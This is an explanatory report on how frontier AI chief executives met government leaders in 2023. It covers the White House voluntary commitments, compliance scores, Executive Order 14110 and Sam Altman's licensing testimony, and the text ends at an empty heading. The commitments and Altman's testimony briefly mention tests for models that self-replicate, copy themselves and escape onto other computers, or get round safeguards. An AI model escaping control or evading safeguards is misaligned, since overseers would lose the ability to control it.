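# Frontier AI executives' direct access to heads of government in 2023

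## Governments, AI companies and the rules in place before May 2023

In 2023 the chief executives of the leading artificial intelligence companies met presidents, prime ministers and their closest officials in person. The best-known meetings took place at the White House on 4 May and at Downing Street on 24 May, and Sam Altman of OpenAI saw other leaders on a tour of 22 countries. Meanwhile, governments in Washington, London and Brussels were deciding whether and how to regulate the companies' products. Critics have argued that the meetings let an industry shape its own rules. Defenders reply that officials needed to hear from the few people who knew the technology well. Much of that dispute depends on timing, especially on what governments had already written down before the meetings.

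### The companies and their chief executives

On 30 November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions and requests in conversation. OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a research preview to collect users' feedback, and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, and had more than 100 million by early February 2023.

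GPT-4, a stronger model that could take in images as well as text, followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in about the bottom tenth. GPT-4 still invented facts and made simple reasoning errors. OpenAI had also asked more than 50 experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to probe the model for dangerous behaviour, although no law in the United States, Britain or the EU required this.

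General-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks, were also called foundation models in the debates of 2023. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which in 2023 meant those at least as capable as GPT-4. The companies that build them are called frontier labs, and in 2023 these were mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Altman ran OpenAI. Dario Amodei, once OpenAI's vice president of research, ran Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Demis Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Hassabis's superior, was chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Satya Nadella was chief executive of Microsoft.

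These companies competed for customers but had financial ties. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and announced a much larger investment in January 2023, which press reports put at $10 billion. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and the two companies had designed a supercomputer together for this purpose. Google owned DeepMind and, according to press reports in February 2023, had invested about $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of about 10%. A government that invited all five executives therefore heard from two large corporations and three labs that depended on one or the other for money and computers.

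The main meetings of the year were these:

| Date (2023) | Place | From the companies | From governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Tokyo | Altman | Prime Minister Fumio Kishida |
| 4 May | White House | Altman, Amodei, Nadella, Pichai | Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials; President Joe Biden joined briefly |
| May and June | Altman's tour of 22 countries | Altman | Presidents and prime ministers, among them Emmanuel Macron of France and Narendra Modi of India |
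| 24 May | Downing Street | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak |
| 21 July | White House | Leaders of seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Biden |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley Park, England | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, among others | Sunak as host; Harris and other leaders and ministers |

### What governments had already written

The Biden administration had two general documents on AI, and neither had legal force. The older was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the president's science office published on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT. As the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) sets out, it lists five protections that everyone in America should have:

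- safe and effective systems
- freedom from discrimination by algorithms
- control over personal data
- notice that an automated system is in use, with an explanation of its decisions
- a way to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human being

Officials were concerned with harms that had already happened. Employers had used software to watch workers, schools had wrongly accused students of cheating, and police had arrested people for crimes they did not commit. Most of the follow-up was guidance, though some of it rested on older, enforceable law. The consumer finance regulator, for instance, confirmed that a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm made the decision. The announcement did not address catastrophe from future models or single out the companies that built the largest models.

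The other document was the AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had ordered and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, released on 26 January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation, and it divides the work of handling AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST developed it through a slower and more open process than a meeting with four guests, spending 18 months on it and receiving about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

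The UK government had just decided against a new AI law. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), came out on 29 March, eight weeks before the Downing Street meeting. It sets out five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest a decision, and leaves existing regulators to apply them in their own fields instead of creating a new AI regulator. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty later to have "due regard" to the principles, but only if the voluntary version fell short. They judged specific rules for foundation models premature because such rules might stifle innovation.

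But the white paper later discusses ideas that a reader might easily date to the summer. One is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Ministers wanted a central unit to track risks across the economy, including improbable but grave ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Another is compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Officials suggested monitoring it, perhaps with a legal duty to report models over a certain size, and consulted on the idea. The paper also mentions a Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had already announced, to build up British capability. The online copy was corrected in July 2023, but only in the wording of consultation questions.

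These ideas were published before the executives met Sunak, but companies may still have influenced them. The government wrote that discussions with industry, researchers and regulators had informed its plans for the central unit and the other functions around it.

Unlike the American and British governments, the EU was already writing a binding law about AI in general. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021) called the proposal the first legal framework on AI anywhere. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament each settle a position on such a proposal, then negotiate a common text.

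The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and put heavy requirements on others that it classed as high-risk. General-purpose models do not fit this scheme well because they have no single use. In *General Approach on AI Act*, the Council of the EU (2022) proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might become part of a high-risk product. A separate legal act would set the details later, after consultation and an impact assessment. The Council adopted this position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. Negotiations among 27 governments take longer than that, so officials in Brussels were discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI was already lobbying officials there about it in 2022.

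The European Parliament took longer than the Council to agree its position on the AI Act, and went further. Its members reached a provisional political deal on 27 April 2023, a week before the White House meeting, according to the news report *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Two committees approved the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* lists tailor-made rules for "foundation models like GPT" among its contents. The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position in mid-June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) by SCL, the technology lawyers' society. Parliament still had to negotiate with the Council, which left companies plenty of time to press for changes.

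### Two public letters

While officials drafted policy, two public appeals made the dangers of advanced AI front-page news. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human survival. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market.

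The letter also lists policies: new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm. These ideas were public in March, so an executive who raised one later was not necessarily its source. The signers cited a recent OpenAI statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and wrote that this point had arrived. They also objected in principle to the position that the executives were about to occupy: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

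The technology news site The Decoder named the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI among the signers. Researchers who signed included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the language-model critic Gary Marcus, three DeepMind researchers and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March, the day of the British white paper. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Pichai and Nadella did not sign, and the labs did not pause.

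The second appeal came on 30 May from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and three of those five did sign it. In a single sentence, the signers called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei at the head of its notable signers, together with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 names on the first day. Pichai and Nadella are not among the notable signers in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which includes Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz.

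Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both the March letter and the May statement. A lab chief who accepted the letter would have had to halt his own next model, whereas the statement committed him to nothing in particular. That may be why people who disagreed about remedies could sign it. The statement also cannot explain the May invitations, because it came out after the White House and Downing Street meetings.

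### Kinds of influence and how to test for them

Companies try to sway governments in several ways, and the arguments about 2023 often run them together.

Ordinary lobbying means trying to persuade officials or legislators about a particular law or decision, usually through staff, consultants and written submissions. OpenAI did this in 2022 when it approached EU officials about the draft AI Act. Direct access is narrower and rarer. It means an in-person meeting between a company's chief executive and a head of government or that leader's closest officials, such as the one at the White House on 4 May 2023. A chief executive may lobby at such a meeting or may simply answer questions.

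Agenda-setting means influencing which problems a government takes up, rather than which rules it adopts. The extinction statement is a clear example because it contains only a claim about what deserves attention and proposes no rules. This influence is easy to overlook because a company can determine what a law is about even if it loses every argument over the wording.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Economists' standard example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled routes and fares from 1938 and let no new major airline into the market for four decades, protecting existing airlines from competition. A photograph of executives at a cabinet table is evidence of access, but showing capture requires a rule, or the absence of one, that favours the industry at the public's expense, and some reason to think the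 industry brought it about.

Three questions help to sort the claims.

1. Did the idea exist before the meeting? If a government had already published it, the executives cannot have introduced it that day. They may still have moved it up the list, from a box deep in a white paper to a prime minister's speech, and their companies may have planted it earlier through ordinary lobbying.

2. Did a text or a decision change after the meeting? Here the EU offers the best evidence, because its institutions publish successive positions that anyone can compare line by line. The White House and Downing Street work mostly out of sight, so a change there may show only in an announcement, with no earlier draft to set beside it.

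3. Would the change probably have come anyway? This is the hardest to answer, since nobody can rerun 2023 without the meetings. Other pressures pushed in the same direction that spring: ChatGPT's sudden popularity, the pause letter, and rival governments that each wanted to lead on AI. The case for influence is stronger where a government adopted something specific that the executives wanted and few others were asking for, and weaker where officials had begun the work already or where governments that received no such visitors did much the same.

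## The White House meeting of 4 May and the voluntary commitments of July

### The meeting of 4 May

The invitation sent to the four chief executives who came to the White House on 4 May 2023 included Biden's "expectation that companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before releasing them. Reuters quoted the invitation in *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023).

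Vice President Harris led the meeting, and Biden dropped by. The official White House press summary lists ten people on the government side: Harris, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, the president's science adviser Arati Prabhakar, chief of staff Jeff Zients, his deputy for policy Bruce Reed, senior adviser Mike Donilon, the White House counsel, and Biden's domestic and economic policy chiefs. The guests were Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai.

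Hassabis did not attend. The White House had invited four American companies, and Pichai, his superior, represented Google. It did not invite Mark Zuckerberg of Meta either. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) reports that an official told CNN the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side". Anthropic fits that description poorly, because it did not open its own chatbot site to the general public until July. Officials seem to have chosen the companies they thought had the most capable models, and Meta trailed OpenAI by that standard.

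According to the readout, the discussion covered three subjects:

- how open companies should be with policymakers and the public about their systems
- how to evaluate and verify that a system is safe and works as intended
- how to protect systems from attackers

Officials also called on the companies to act consistently with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the NIST risk framework. The readout attributes nothing to the executives except agreement that more work was needed and a promise to keep talking. Because the White House wrote it for the press, it is poor evidence of what the executives asked for.

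Officials had already told reporters what they would announce that day. *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023) reported that the government would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, and that the White House budget office would issue guidance within months on how federal agencies may use AI. The four invited companies, along with Hugging Face, Nvidia and Stability AI, had also agreed to let hackers test their models in public in August at DEF CON, a security convention in Las Vegas. Heather Frase of Georgetown University considered the event a useful burst of creative attacks, though perhaps less thorough than a long audit.

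None of these measures can have come out of the conversation on 4 May, because officials had prepared them beforehand. But the DEF CON plan shows that the White House and the companies had been in contact before the chief executives arrived.

### How the commitments came about

The readout does not mention voluntary commitments. But Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, later told the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) that Biden and Harris had brought the chief executives in "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". He said officials then worked on the text with the companies, who "came back in July". Buchanan was speaking a year afterwards and may have made the process sound more planned than it was. The White House may also have kept an unfinished idea out of a press summary.

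White House officials seem to have drafted the July commitments. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) describes them as "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration", but also praises the president for bringing the industry together to "hammer out" concrete steps. *The precautionary principle*, an announcement from Inflection AI, one of the smaller signers, describes working alongside the White House. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed with leading the government-wide effort that produced both the commitments and the later executive order. Common Sense Media was praising its new hire, but the claim fits Reed's job as deputy chief of staff for policy.

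None of these accounts shows which clauses came from officials and which from the companies, though there are a few clues. The companies asked for a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices, according to the White House fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and two of the eight commitments are about security. But security had already been on the agenda on 4 May, so the request does not prove that the companies introduced the subject. Buchanan credited civil society with the idea of public reports on each model. Officials also consulted 20 other governments, including Kenya and South Korea.

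Officials were also working on binding measures, so the companies negotiated their voluntary commitments while expecting rules. A White House press digest from June 2023, archived by the American Presidency Project, contains a report that officials were preparing several actions for the summer, including executive orders.

That expectation gave the companies one reason to sign. A company can more easily accept a promise it helped write than an order it has not seen, and it may hope that the order will be based on the promise. The promises also required little change where they matched existing practice. The first item on Microsoft's own longer list, dated two days before the White House event, is a pledge that the company "will continue to test" its systems (Microsoft, 2023). Political persuasion may also have helped. The Blaze, relaying an NBC News report, wrote that aides credited former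 president Barack Obama with preparing companies to accept testing before release.

In September, Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who was then running Inflection, told the Financial Times that the United States should make every buyer of Nvidia's AI chips sign up to "at least the voluntary commitments", as Fortune (2023) reported. Sincere worry about the technology could explain this proposal, as could a wish to hold rivals to the commitments Inflection had signed, and nothing on record distinguishes between the two motives.

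Direct access by chief executives had opened the process, but other people did most of the work that followed. Biden announced the commitments on 21 July with representatives of seven companies present: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He spoke from 1:18 to 1:24 p.m., according to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden said that he and Harris had met "these leaders" two months earlier and that most of them were back. The companies from the May meeting were back, but of their four chief executives, only Amodei was on the guest list in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were due to send their presidents, Brad Smith, Greg Brockman and Kent Walker.

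### The eight commitments

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is only a few pages long. A clause near the top limits the commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. This exempted everything already on the market, as well as any later model less powerful than GPT-4, such as a new model from a company that was catching up. The text gives no way to measure "more powerful".

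The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. There were eight.

1. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. Companies promised to test major new models internally and with outside experts, and to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, self-replication and bias. An outsider can see whether a company publishes results, but has no standard for judging whether the tests were good enough. The companies did not promise to hold back a model that failed. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 in this way.

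2. Sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Companies also promised to set up or join a forum for common standards. Anybody can check who belongs to a forum, but its members' exchanges are usually private. This was newer than most of the list, since the frontier labs had no joint body of their own for the purpose.

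3. Protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds them can run the model without its developer. Companies promised to store unreleased weights securely, limit access to employees who need it, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal them. A company cannot publish much detail about this without helping thieves, so outside checking is hard. The labs already had every commercial reason to guard their weights.

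4. Rewarding outsiders who find flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes. This is easy to check, because a bounty that nobody knows about is useless. OpenAI had opened a bounty programme for software flaws in April 2023 but had excluded tricks that made a model ignore its safeguards. The commitment went further in one respect, since it named unsafe behaviour as an example of what to reward. But a company could also comply by adding its AI systems to an existing bug bounty.

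5. Marking AI-generated audio and images, with a watermark or a record of where the file came from, and building tools to detect the marks. Users can test this for themselves. Text is not covered, although text was the main product of ChatGPT and Claude. The fact sheet blurs the point by speaking of AI-generated "content" in general. Microsoft had helped found an industry group on the origin of digital media in 2021, so some of the groundwork existed.

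6. Publishing a report with each significant new model in scope, setting out its capabilities, limits, safety tests and effects on society. Here publication is the promise itself, so it is the commitment that the public can check most directly. A reader can confirm that a report exists and covers the right headings, but not that it is complete. Much of this was already normal practice among the leading companies.

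7. Giving priority to research on harms to society. Companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. Large technology companies had such teams already. The wording is so broad that it is hard to imagine a company admitting a breach.

8. Using AI for society's greatest problems, such as climate change, early detection of cancer and cyberattacks, and supporting education about AI. The text contains no amounts or deadlines. Google DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins would have counted years earlier.

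The first six commitments closely follow the three subjects in the readout of the 4 May meeting: evaluation, security and openness. The emphasis had shifted since the Blueprint of October 2022. The July text includes discrimination among the subjects for testing, reporting and research, but omits the Blueprint's promises of an explanation and a human alternative.

That change of emphasis matches what the labs talked about in 2023, which is consistent with the executives having set the agenda. It would be rash to attribute all of it to them, because anyone who had used GPT-4 would have asked about the same things, and because the commitments concern companies that build models, whereas the Blueprint was mostly about organisations that use AI to make decisions about people.

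### The case against and the reply

The commitments carried no penalties. When NPR asked how the White House would hold companies to them, Zients said the government would use "every lever" it had but needed legislation, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). One lever was consumer-protection law, under which the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives customers with a public promise. The commission would still have had to show that a company had broken a promise, which the wording made difficult. Axios noted that the pledges had no benchmarks and that the White House could offer no timetable for companies' reports or for outside checks.

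"Independent experts" would carry out part of the companies' testing, but Kahn (2023), in *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge*, pointed out that nobody had said who they would be or who would judge their independence. For high-risk systems, Microsoft's separate list specifies qualified experts "independent of the product teams" that built them, a definition that a Microsoft employee in another department could meet.

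Kahn also asked how Meta could promise to protect model weights while giving them away. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 models three days before the White House event, and somebody had leaked the original LLaMA weights earlier in the year. A spokesperson replied that openness helps outsiders to find and fix weaknesses. The wording of the commitment allowed for Meta's approach, because it protects only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and a company that intends to publish can say that it has considered the risks first. Users can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, and Kahn thought the administration had not grappled with this.

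Other critics feared that the pledges would substitute for law. Axios said they could be used to justify moving slowly on tougher legislation, and listed what they left out: the data used to train models, payment to its creators, privacy rights and jobs. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that later hired Reed, said that technology companies often do not "walk the walk" on voluntary pledges (O'Brien and Miller, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called for enforceable rules from Congress and regulators (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023).

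Officials mostly agreed that promises were not enough. The July text calls the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Zients told Axios (2023) that legislation would be needed to hire experts, hold companies accountable and make the measures last. Officials defended the commitments on grounds of speed. Zients said that government had learned from social media that it could not chase the technology, and the White House had a signed text 11 weeks after the May meeting. Prabhakar said the government had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe, which she called "a bad place to be in", and promised "waves of action". Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023) reported that she was relying in part on the cooperation of the same companies.

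In the Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar argued that officials can write and refine soft law, meaning standards without legal force, much faster than legislation. That is true, but because these standards depend on the companies' consent, companies can also quickly stop following them.

Congress passed no law to make the commitments binding before Biden left office in January 2025, as the critics had feared. That does not show that the pledges caused the delay. Congress had also failed for years to agree on a general privacy law, although there was no comparable White House pledge on privacy. The administration's use of its own powers is a clearer test of the officials' defence, and it did use them to follow up on the commitments.

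### The Frontier Model Forum and Executive Order 14110

On 26 July, five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. They were the same four companies that Harris had met in May, and four of the seven original signers of the commitments. The forum was the main body for carrying out the second commitment, on information sharing. It provided the place to share standards that the commitment called for, and its members later published technical reports on safety methods. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

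Eight more companies signed the commitments on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". Officials had also rewritten the scope, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The new version covers generative models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model, so a company that signed in September could not avoid the commitments by staying well behind OpenAI. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024.

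On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its main power over frontier labs came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Department of Commerce when they were training certain very large models, how they were protecting the weights, and what their red-team tests had found.

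The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of the general threshold. Like the July commitments, the general threshold was aimed at future models, but it replaced the phrase "more powerful" with a number that companies could calculate.

The order turned parts of the first and third commitments into a legal duty to report. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the order built on the commitments and forced companies to hand over much more detailed test results than they had promised to publish. He added that it did not limit what they could develop, and that the government could not compel them to make the information public. He also said that the companies supported the new AI Safety Institute, which the administration had created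 inside the Department of Commerce as a result of the order, and had promised it early access to their systems.

The sequence weakens the claim that the July promises were a way to avoid regulation, at least on the administration's side, because the companies came under a binding duty within 101 days of the announcement. The duty was light, though. The companies had to give the government information, but they still decided whether to release their models, and much of what they had to report came from work they had already promised to do.

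### How well the companies kept their promises

No official body checked whether companies kept the July commitments, but Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford did. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the text, and scored all 16 signers on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole group settled the rest.

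OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, Apple came last with four, and the average was 53%.

| Signed | Scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

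The top six companies were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may have helped, but these companies are rich and have large safety and policy staffs, so they would probably have published more anyway. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Inflection, the exception in the first group, had lost Suleyman and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024.

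The averages by commitment are more revealing.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly passed automatically; the other half averaged 84% |
| Public reports | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on societal harms | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
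| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum; only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
| Society's greatest problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

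The paper reports two different sets of scores for Palantir. The text lists zero for protecting weights and 37% overall, while the score sheet lists full marks for weights and 47% overall. Using the score sheet's figures raises the average for weights to 23%, which is still the lowest of the eight. Scale AI's total also differs between the text and the score sheet, by one point out of 30.

Companies did best where disclosure helped to sell the product. All of them described what their models could do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market gives them a clear incentive to do so. They did worse on insider threats and on bounties for outsiders who report flaws. The result for model weights needs careful interpretation, since a company with good security has reason not to describe it. But at least one company met each of the three indicators for weights, so some disclosure was evidently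 possible. The low score for bounties is harder to excuse, because a company that wants outsiders to report flaws gains nothing from hiding the reward.

All these figures measure only public evidence of compliance, and apart from the reports in the sixth commitment, the companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did. Weak and strong efforts can also get the same yes-or-no score. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

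Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had earlier found a similar pattern when she asked the seven original signers for evidence one year on. Six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her findings, the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside testers and reporting to the public.

Neither study can show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI, for example, earned points for outside testing, which it had adopted before the White House asked for it. The commitments are most likely to have influenced developments that began after July 2023, such as the Frontier Model Forum and the agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But the companies also faced pressure to take such steps from the executive order and the British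 government.

### What stands in late 2026

Donald Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending its requirement to report large training runs. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI.

The July commitments were meant as a temporary step towards the order, but they outlasted it because they had never depended on it. Trump did not undo them, as Wang and colleagues note, and the companies had promised to keep them until regulation replaced them. In a reply that the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, published that February, Amazon said it was still investing in safety in line with the commitments and pointed to its red-teaming and its work on marking content. Anthropic has published a page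 that lists each of its promises to governments alongside what it has done about them. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same and that future commitments include a duty to report.

Criticism has become harsher since the order was revoked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several kinds of AI governance, groups the July commitments with later international pledges and the labs' own safety policies. It rates the group as failing on four of six criteria and strained on the other two, the weakest design in its sample. It argues that labs choose the risks and the tests and can revise their promises alone, while competition rewards whoever spends less on safety. The objection that labs write their own rules fits company policies better than the July text, which White House officials wrote with the companies. The concern about competition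 applies to both, and is stronger now that no federal reporting requirement backs the promises.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is more hopeful. It describes companies as moving from principles and voluntary commitments towards specific requirements for research, testing and release decisions. Companies apply these requirements to themselves, so both assessments can be right. A lab may have a much more detailed safety process than it had in 2023 and still be the only judge of whether it follows that process.

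In mid-2026 the Trump administration invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to the White House to review the finished version of an AI oversight framework, according to Schwartz and Palazzolo in *White House to Host AI Companies on Tuesday to Review AI Framework*. The framework's procedure for AI labs is voluntary, like the commitments of 2023.

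## The proposal to license the most powerful AI systems

The July commitments and the executive order after them let companies decide whether to release a model. Under a licensing rule, a developer would need a government permit to build or release models above some threshold, and the government could withdraw the permit. Altman asked for such a rule on 16 May 2023, twelve days after the White House meeting, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

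### What Altman asked for

Altman brought up licensing before any senator did. In his opening statement, he suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, drew a comparison with nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a licence from the commission that governs their construction. Graham wanted an agency that could do the same for AI and put a company out of business if necessary, and Altman agreed.

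John Kennedy of Louisiana then asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman named three:

1. a new licensing agency for projects whose capabilities exceed a set level, with the power to revoke a licence
2. safety standards, in the form of tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers
3. audits by independent experts, in addition to checks by the company and the agency

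Mazie Hirono of Hawaii pointed out that nobody needs a licensing scheme to make companies label fake images. Altman agreed, and said that the licence was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what current models could do. Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him on where the line would fall. Altman replied that the easiest measure was the amount of compute that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to change over time. He preferred a line based on capabilities, such as changing people's beliefs or behaviour, or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects would work under lighter rules.

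Altman also offered licensing as an alternative to the pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had called for in March. He told Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, that tests before training made more sense than stopping for a fixed number of months.

Blumenthal thanked the companies for meeting privately with senators before the hearing and "helping to guide what we're going to do". Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend qualified people.

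Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international version of the idea. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They proposed that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency oversee any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict how widely companies deployed them, and require audits. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find the projects. Companies could begin with voluntary steps, and individual countries could follow.

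A body that licensed the most powerful AI systems would have had more power than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which it was compared. The IAEA checks what states declare about their nuclear material, but it does not license reactors or decide who may switch one on.

Altman and his colleagues wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave individual countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. They said companies and open-source projects should be able to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, which they called burdensome. They thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies, so everything OpenAI then sold would have been exempt. In the same week, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe over the EU's AI Act, whose draft covered models already on sale.

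### How a licence would work

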